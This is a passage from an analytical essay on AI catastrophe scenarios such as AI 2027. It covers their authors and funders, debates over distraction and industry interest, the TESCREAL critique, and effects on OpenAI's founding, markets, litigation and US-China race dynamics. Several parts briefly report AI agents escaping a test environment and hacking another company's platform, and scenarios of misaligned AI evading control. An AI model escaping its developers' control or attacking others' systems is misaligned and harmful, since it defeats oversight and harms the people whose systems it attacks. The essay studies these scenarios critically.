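Oldenburg and Papyshev are the most open about their own position. They recommend pragmatism, which means starting with pilot projects, judging policies by their observed results and correcting mistakes. They cite South Korea's Covid-19 response, in which the government acted quickly and kept revising its measures, as proof that pragmatism need not lead to paralysis. They would keep worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, which is close to what Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded their own numbers.

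Pragmatism, like Weick's wrong map, works only if people notice their mistakes and survive them. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, and that most AI failures today are visible and correctable. They acknowledge that some people expect the decisive AI failure to be irreversible. They leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds, but their recommendation depends on it. If Barnett and colleagues are right that problems will show up in time for people to correct them, a detailed story about 2027 adds little to a good record of incidents. If they are wrong, regulators will need a way to think about an accident before it happens.

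## Who writes the scenarios, and who gains from them

If regulators need to imagine accidents before they happen, somebody has to write the scenarios they use. The best-known ones come from a fairly small group of people, many of whom know each other, and a few donors fund much of the work. Knowing this helps readers see what the scenarios as a whole may leave out, though it doesn't refute any of them.

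### The writers

The AI Futures Project lists seven staff and works from Berkeley, California, where MIRI and METR also have offices. Kokotajlo came from OpenAI. Larsen worked at MIRI, and Dean and Brendan Halstead held fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Lauren Mangla worked at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and Nicole Sanna at EA Funds, an effective altruist grant-maker. Lifland built forecasting and research tools. Mangla's internships are the only government experience in any of the biographies. That seems thin for a group whose scenarios depend on the decisions of American presidents and Chinese leaders, though its eighty or so reviewers must have filled some of the gaps.

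The group has had little trouble reaching people in government, despite its small size. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its appeal for donations, the AI Futures Project (2025), which had seven employees, described plans to run several tabletop exercises for senior officials in Washington that May, and perhaps to reach hundreds of people there within the year. It also expected to keep meeting members of Congress who asked.

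### The donors

The project's main funders are a major individual donor it does not name and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2.035 million for the project, the largest sum on the list. Of this, $500,000 depended on other donors giving too, and $95,000 was an early grant. The project announced the remaining $1.44 million in September 2025, along with $3.05 million from private donors.

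Tallinn decides with the help of evaluators, and in 2025 there were twelve. Soares sat on the six-person main panel, which recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz sat on a three-person panel on freedom, which recommended $361,000. A third panel, on fairness, included Kasirzadeh and recommended nothing. Both Soares and Mowshowitz later praised much of Plan A. Their praise was probably sincere, but it came from people who already had a connection to the project.

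Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a much larger funder. Its biggest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its grants influence who is available to write scenarios, although it isn't one of the AI Futures Project's main funders. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. Halstead is a former MATS scholar.

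Several of these donors also own, or have owned, parts of AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, Tallinn was the lead investor, and the others included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. All four turn up again as AI safety funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose estimates are rough and partly overlap:

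| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Link to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn invested in Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Schmidt invested in Anthropic |
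| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |

Coefficient Giving gave roughly three quarters of the listed funders' total in 2025. If the forecasts are right, about a seventh of the 2026 total will come from the foundation that part-owns OpenAI. AI companies also pay for some safety research directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with contributions from Tallinn and several foundations.

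*AI 2027* also had a link to venture capital. Astral Codex Ten introduced Jonas Vollmer, then the project's chief operating officer, as a venture capitalist at Macroscopic. He is no longer on the staff list.

### Do catastrophe stories distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. A week later, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. Academics have said similar things in interviews. One interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

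The claim has four parts:

1. Stories about catastrophe make people pay more attention to catastrophe.
2. They then pay less attention to present harms, such as biased software and fake videos.
3. As a result, those harms get less money and less of lawmakers' time.
4. The harms deserve the money and time more than catastrophe does.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first two parts in three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real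 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how average ratings changed after people read the catastrophe headlines, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
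|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously. Mostly they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, but only Study 1's increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction (P = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found no fall. The results of Studies 2 and 3 average out at a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would matter little even if it were real.

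So the second part of the claim looks mostly wrong about public opinion. But reading five headlines is different from spending an afternoon with *AI 2027*, and the experiments can't show how a year of such stories would affect people. Participants in the first two studies also answered questions about supporting and signing a petition, which is closer to political action, but the article tests for distraction only in the three kinds of rating. No one in the experiments had to divide a budget or an agenda, so the third part of the claim remains open.

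The available evidence on money is mildly against the claim. Coefficient Giving's total spending grew by more than half in 2025, so it could triple its technical AI safety grants without cutting its other work. The same donors probably wouldn't have paid for research on bias otherwise, either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million as going to AI, while the fairness panel recommended $1.8 million in grants, or 5%. These included $170,000 for a Cornell lab that studies responsible AI, which might well have received nothing from a fund with no interest in AI catastrophe. The effect could be different for government research budgets, because they are larger and their totals are often fixed in advance.

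The argument about lawmakers' time centres on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. Bareis and colleagues report that critics think bills like this steer American debate towards speculative threats. Yet in the month before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he signed 17 others on generative AI, including laws against deepfakes, so the legislature evidently had time for both. It might still have passed stronger laws on present harms if SB 1047 had taken up less of the debate. Comparing hearing time in states with and without such a bill would help to settle this.

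Many campaigners have the opposite worry, that stories of extinction don't hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about existential risk has not mobilised the public, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They say concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. One of them works for the Centre for Future Generations, which wrote the five Brussels scenarios, so this is partly a criticism from inside the field. If they are right, the stories can hardly be distracting much of the public.

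If the distraction claim were true, a scenario's forecasts would be no worse, but the scenario would do less to widen readers' options. They would learn of a new danger to act on and see fewer other problems as worth solving.

### Do the stories serve AI companies?

A writer for The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to worry about it. One suggested answer was that warning about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with existing harms. Grba goes further and accuses "corporate-leaning institutes" of helping the industry spread speculation about AI.

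One version of the charge is that catastrophe stories work as advertising. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a product that codes better than any human, followed by one that makes a year's progress in a week. An investor who believed such products were coming but dismissed the catastrophe would have good reason to buy shares in AI companies.

Tallinn is the best-documented case of someone whose worry about AI led him to invest in it, though his reasons were different. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* traces his concern to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky near San Francisco's airport in 2009. He then backed DeepMind and Anthropic because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had feared from the start that founding Anthropic might speed up the competition. By 2023 he thought his plan had failed, and he wanted governments to cap the computing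 power that companies could use to train a model. A warning about AI therefore helped finance two leading AI companies, but this doesn't show that anyone gave the warning for that purpose. Tallinn now funds campaigns for speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, which could easily reduce the value of his shares.

*AI 2027* does not look like advertising either. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand. Under Plan A, the leading companies would also lose their secrets and their lead.

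Job prospects give writers a subtler interest. Coefficient Giving complains that people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in 2025. A writer who may want such a job has some reason to avoid concluding that the companies should close. This incentive can't be overwhelming, since MIRI concludes almost exactly that, but its influence would be hard to detect in writers who stop just short of that conclusion.

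The other version of the charge is that large firms might welcome a frightening story if it led to rules that hurt their smaller rivals more. If complying with a safety law cost $2 million, that would be 2% of the cost of a model that takes $100 million to train, and 40% of the cost of a $5 million model. Some evidence supports this. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, and in the same month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

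SB 1047 then tested whether the companies would support a strict law based on those fears. It required safety testing and made companies liable for some catastrophic harms. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt and its costs would have fallen on the firms that were supposed to benefit. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in part that it focused only on the largest models.

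The SB 1047 episode is strong evidence against the idea that big AI companies welcome any rules that fear of catastrophe produces. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they acknowledge the danger in general terms and then resist specific duties. A company could sincerely want a federal licensing system and dislike liability under state law. It could also enjoy looking responsible without accepting binding duties. The episode fits both explanations, and under either one, the companies seem to use the scenarios selectively without controlling them.

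If the stories did serve the companies, their accuracy as predictions would suffer most, because they would tend to exaggerate how fast the leading companies were moving and how far ahead they were. The grades of *AI 2027*'s predictions are mixed evidence for this. *AI 2027* overstated the leading company's margin and the benchmark scores, as an advertisement would, but slightly underestimated that company's revenue.

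### Do the stories express one ideology?

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of seven connected movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology transforming humanity, and some versions also look forward to settling space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

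Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say the movements share members, money and a vision of vast numbers of enhanced beings. In their view, this vision drives both the race to build general AI and much of the talk about making it safe. They would prefer companies to build systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test.

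They are right that the movements overlap. Tallinn's path from a conversation with Yudkowsky to funding half the organisations in this section is one example, and the former employers of the AI Futures Project's staff are another. It is much less clear that the movements share a belief. The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *Asterisk* magazine that the label groups together people who disagree about the most important questions. In an earlier reply to Torres, the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh called the idea close to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism has a long left-wing tradition. The label also covers both Andreessen's camp and Yudkowsky's, though they want opposite policies. Torres answers that both camps expect a utopia if superintelligence goes well. Many people in both camps do expect that, but they still disagree about policy.

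The ideology matters when writers decide which outcomes in a scenario count as good or bad, but the history of eugenics doesn't bear on whether Agent-4 is plausible. Grba notes that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, people who lived contentedly for a million years with today's technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, which many readers would dispute.

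*AI 2027*'s race ending needs no such definition, since nearly everyone thinks it would be bad if everybody died. The slowdown ending does need one. It closes with people settling the solar system and preparing to go further, and it presents this as the hopeful outcome. Readers who share the community's hopes may see a happy ending, though with a worrying committee in it. Other readers may think both endings are bad and wonder what the authors were trying to save.

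Shared understanding suffers here. People can agree on how events lead to catastrophe without sharing the writers' values, but they will find it harder to agree on what would count as avoiding one. Writers could reduce the problem by ending the hopeful branch earlier, when people have kept control but have not yet decided what to do with it.

### Whose futures are missing

Oldenburg and Papyshev say that writers such as Bostrom and Tegmark favour government by experts and push wider democratic debate aside. This criticism is a little unfair to *AI 2040*, where an election decides whether America seeks a deal. But few people outside the community have helped to write its scenarios.

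The funding follows the same pattern. Among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in Nairobi, received $369,000 and the Singapore AI Safety Hub $336,000. The two grants together made up about 2% of the total and were roughly a third of what the AI Futures Project received. Neither was specifically for writing scenarios.

Writers in Asia have imagined different futures. *AI 2041* (2021), by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, has ten stories set in cities such as Mumbai, Lagos, Seoul and Shanghai. In the Mumbai story, a family joins an insurance scheme whose AI adjusts their premiums as they go about their lives. When the daughter grows close to a classmate, the premiums rise. Nobody gave the AI information about caste, but it has learned from the data to rate someone from his background as a worse risk.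 The system does what its owners want and stays under human control, yet it enforces caste prejudice.

*AI 2027* has nothing like the Mumbai story, which can lead readers to think of measures such as requiring insurers to explain a change in price. But *AI 2041* offers little help with an AI like Agent-4, because Lee doubted that AI would match people's general abilities by 2041. He also ran Google's business in China and invests in AI companies, so a story from outside America can come from someone just as close to the industry.

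Members of the public have mostly been asked for recommendations rather than scenarios. During the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven ordinary people to follow the public events around it. Their recommendations included training for people whose work would change and a lasting role for citizens in governing AI. *AI 2027* includes neither. Eleven people can't speak for a country, though, and nobody asked them to predict what would happen next.

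The best example of outsiders writing the scenarios themselves comes from outside AI. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 South Africans met at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch, and wrote four scenarios for the country's next ten years. The group included politicians from rival parties, trade unionists, economists and businesspeople. Adam Kahane of Shell ran the meetings. In one scenario, called Icarus, a popular new government spends heavily to correct past injustices, and the economy then collapses.

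That warning would have sounded like an excuse for doing nothing if a bank had written it, but some of its writers belonged to the African National Congress, which expected to govern. Two participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later ran a cautious economic policy as finance minister and governor of the central bank. It is uncertain how much the exercise shaped that policy, since most accounts of its influence come from people who took part. The exercise does suggest a way to improve *AI 2027*, whose chapters on China have no Chinese co-author. Engineers and officials in Beijing could write the scenes in which DeepCent's managers decide whether to trust their own AI. American readers would then learn whether people there fear losing control of AI in the same way, and Chinese readers would have less reason to dismiss the story as American propaganda.

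## What scenarios cause once they are published

A scenario can change the future it describes, because some of its readers act on it. Kokotajlo had this in mind when he told Huang that his team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert K. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once. By this definition, if AI companies would have raced anyway, a story about a race is accurate rather than self-fulfilling.

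A prediction can also defeat itself. Merton's 1936 example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed the trend Marx described.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a similar effect in finance. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) examines the formula for pricing stock options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, developed in the early 1970s. At first, market prices often differed widely from the formula's. Traders then bought printed sheets of the formula's prices and traded on the differences, which shrank as a result. MacKenzie calls a theory performative when using it changes the thing it describes, and the options formula was an especially strong case. After the crash of 1987, prices moved away from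 the formula again and did not return, so the effect need not be permanent.

To credit a scenario with an effect, someone has to show that particular people read it, that they did something they would not otherwise have done, and that their actions made a difference. For the best-known AI scenarios, there is usually good evidence only that particular people read them.

### When a warning works

A warning that reduces a risk can make the forecaster who gave it look inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 40% chance, governments respond, and the real chance falls to 5%. The Brier score, which forecasters often use, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The forecaster should expect a score of 0.05 × 0.6² + 0.95 × 0.4², or 0.17. A sceptic who said 5% all along should expect about 0.05. The sceptic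 looks more than three times as accurate, even though the chance fell to 5% only because governments acted on the forecaster's warning.

The usual remedy for a forecast that may change its own outcome is to make it conditional. Lifland and Halstead, for example, predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Anyone can check this forecast if nobody slows down. It no longer applies if somebody does, which is fair but gives forecasters an easy excuse, so they should say beforehand how much slowing would count. A treaty that halts large training runs should cancel a forecast about a whole year, but a two-week pause at one company shouldn't.

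When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the person who warned of it can claim that the warning prevented it. One way to check is to compare places that acted on the warning with places that didn't. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. But Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few problems. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though countries that did little also benefited from software that others had fixed. This kind of comparison isn't possible for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, but it is possible for smaller events in the same scenario. For example, researchers could compare thefts of model weights from companies with good and bad security.

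### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Critics most often cite the case of OpenAI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter the following month. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. That May he wrote to Musk, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December.

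Musk and Altman both knew Bostrom's book before they founded OpenAI, and Altman had praised it in public. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* adds that both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. It is much harder to say whether they would have founded OpenAI without the book, because they gave other reasons. In an interview quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman talked about empowering individuals. In court in 2026, Musk said OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

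The third account is more compatible with the book's influence than it seems, because Musk and Page were arguing about whether it would matter if AI wiped out humanity, the danger Bostrom described. Musk was also testifying in a lawsuit to which he was a party, and he had an interest in presenting himself as the one who cared about safety. Altman's email is better evidence, since he wrote it at the time and only for Musk. It suggests that fear of AI and fear of Google both played a part.

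Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues more broadly that people who warned about AI have sped up its development. He blames OpenAI's founding on Yudkowsky's arguments rather than Bostrom's book, and more immediately on a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, months before they co-founded OpenAI. Altman supported part of this account in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company.

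Landau-Taylor's other evidence concerns money and people more than stories. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met one of its founders at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy arranged a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruist conferences invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 why their campaign wouldn't simply inspire people to build the technology faster. He writes that both accepted this could happen, but neither seemed much interested in the question.

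This is good evidence that the AI safety community helped to start the leading companies. It doesn't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, and nobody has a good estimate. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, six months before Bostrom's book came out, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If DeepMind would have found other backers anyway, and Google would have scaled up its models a year or two later without a rival, then the community perhaps sped up powerful AI by about that much.

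Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* also argues that the warnings backfired, but it blames the claim that human-level AI was close, which Marcus considers hype. Even readers who think superintelligence is impossible can accept this part of the criticism. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that a company can do damage by pursuing something it will never build.

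Altman's reasoning was consistent with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is mostly about how to survive the technology. A reader could finish the book believing that somebody careful should build it. Haggstrom describes a later paper in which Bostrom favoured pressing ahead, though he still thought human extinction was a real possibility. A warning without a proposed alternative leaves readers to choose their own, and wealthy readers who think the technology is inevitable may well decide to build it themselves.

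In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor predicts that if campaigners persuade the American government that AI decides the future, it will fund and organise AI research for the military, as it has with other powerful technologies, and not regulate AI to a halt. By November 2026 it had done neither on the scale he describes. He also argues that delay won't help, because American institutions are getting worse. A LessWrong reader replied that several other technologies likely to arrive in the next 30 years would greatly improve how people govern AI. Landau-Taylor's historical argument is stronger than his case against delay, which depends on a general theory of institutional decline.

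### The vice president's reading

The best-known official reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, interviewed him in Rome for a *New York Times* podcast released on 21 May 2025, seven weeks after the scenario appeared. Vance said he hadn't listened to Kokotajlo's recent episode of the same podcast but had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

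There is little evidence that *AI 2027* taught Vice President Vance to think of AI as a race or to worry about it. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", so he already saw AI as a contest. In July the administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". If the scenario had changed his mind, one would expect his position to change after he read it, but no public change followed.

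The scenario's writers clearly have access to lawmakers. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. He expected automated research to make possible swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. His testimony was very close to the scenario and used a real incident as support. But Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who resigned in protest, and senators might have invited him for that reason alone.

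### A fictional memo and a bad day for shares

Markets react faster than governments, so they ought to give clearer evidence. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In Lichtenberg's (2026) summary of the story, AI displaces white-collar workers on a huge scale, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by 800 points, according to Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026). This was a drop of about 1.6%, which is bad for a single day but not extraordinary.

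Commentators disagreed about the cause:

- DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, named the memo as the main reason for the selling, in a market that was already nervous about AI.
- Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, suggesting that the dip might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.
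- TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to keep his tariffs, though its own writer thought that fear of AI did more of the damage.
- FXStreet (2026) blamed stretched expectations, with investors so committed to rising prices that almost any bad story could have set off selling.

The timing can't show whether the memo or the tariff trouble caused the losses, because investors knew about both before New York opened on Monday. The pattern of losses would be more useful. Tariffs should have hurt importers and manufacturers most, while the memo should have hurt the businesses that fail in its story. But several AI companies were releasing products that threatened those same businesses, so an analyst would still have to separate the memo's effect from the effect of those products.

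The last two explanations can also be true together. FXStreet's nervous investors needed a reason to sell at the same moment, and a memo that everyone had read over the weekend could provide one. An investor didn't have to believe the memo, only to expect that others would sell. Merton's bank fails in the same way, but its depositors cause the failure they fear by withdrawing their money. Selling shares doesn't replace any office workers with AI, and if investors became less willing to fund AI companies, they might even delay the crisis in the memo. So the memo probably contributed to a fall in prices but did little to bring that crisis about.

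DePorre also reports that Citrini clearly said its memo was not a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly wrote that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation, but readers can disregard either disclaimer.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

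- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) use the companies' own warnings to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The plaintiffs add that the defendants are, unfortunately,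 "not wrong".

The effect is documented here, since anyone can read the quotations. But the plaintiffs begin with an incident rather than a warning, describing how hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. They could have sued over such incidents without the quotations, but eleven-year-old quotations alone would have made a weak case. The complaint's opening pages mention neither *AI 2027* nor *Superintelligence*, though they quote the blog post in which Altman praised Bostrom's book. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

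The suit gives executives a reason to say less. A company will probably publish fewer frank estimates if its lawyers expect to see every one in a complaint, and the public would then lose one of its better sources on what developers fear. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports a suit from the other side, in which customers claimed in September 2026 that four companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs did not object to companies asking Congress for rules. A company that takes the warnings seriously therefore risks one kind of lawsuit if it carries on and another if it agrees with its rivals to stop, which is a good argument for having governments set the pace.

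### Does talk of a race cause a race?

Critics of *AI 2027* worry most about its effect on the rivalry between America and China. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, set out the general argument in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). They argue that an actual race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict, but that the rhetoric of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who think they are in a race have little patience for slow discussion of how to share the benefits of AI, and a country that hears its rival talk of winning may start to race out of fear. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend describing AI as a shared effort for the common good, and want researchers to speak up when others exaggerate the contest.

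Whether talk can really start a race depends on what each side wants. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We are cautious | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be cautious, caution is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so caution is better when p is above two thirds. A story that lowers a government's estimate of p from 70% to 60% can therefore cause the race it describes, because the government switches from caution to racing. The rival, reasoning in the same way, then has good reason to be suspicious too.

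Now suppose that getting ahead of a cautious rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so careful language won't help. Defenders of race talk often assume the payoff is 5, while critics often assume it is 3. Vance's answer to Douthat fits the critics' assumption. He said he didn't know whether China would stop, not that America should race regardless.

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is poor evidence that China is racing America to superintelligence, since Chinese policy has concentrated more on using AI throughout the economy. American companies and officials have used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. He worries about what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief about China could lead America to act in ways that make it true. His argument is weaker if China's leaders have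 aims that they don't publish, but the evidence for such aims is thin.

Defenders of these scenarios can reply that describing a race is not endorsing one, and *AI 2027* supports them. Its race ends in extinction, and *AI 2040*, a later work by the same writers, proposes a deal with China. By contrast, "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted a similar explosion of AI progress and urged America to win. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common.

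The reply works well against the accusation that Kokotajlo and his co-authors want a race. It works less well against Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, because in the table above a reader's decision depends on what the reader believes about the rival, not on whether the storyteller approves of racing. A Chinese official could read *AI 2027*, accept its moral completely, and still conclude that Americans expect to sabotage Chinese data centres. An American could conclude from it that China will steal model weights. The sad ending does weaken the reason to race, since a reader who thinks that both sides lose a race will value winning less. This lowers the 3 and the 2 in the table, so caution requires less trust.

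Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* objects to the scenario's picture of America and China and calls it "speculative science fiction". Yet Kokotajlo has moved towards the critics' practical advice. In a conversation Patel hosted in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), he and Ege Erdil, one of the critics who call doom stories unfalsifiable, agreed that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty to handle superintelligence. In his Senate testimony he also described the race as one between Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems to describe the companies' incentives better, and it gives senators something they can regulate without China's consent.

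Researchers could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen American and Chinese readers the race ending, the slowdown ending or Plan A, then asking them how likely the other country is to keep an agreement. If trust falls even among people who say they oppose a race, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are also right about stories that condemn racing.

### Scenarios as training data

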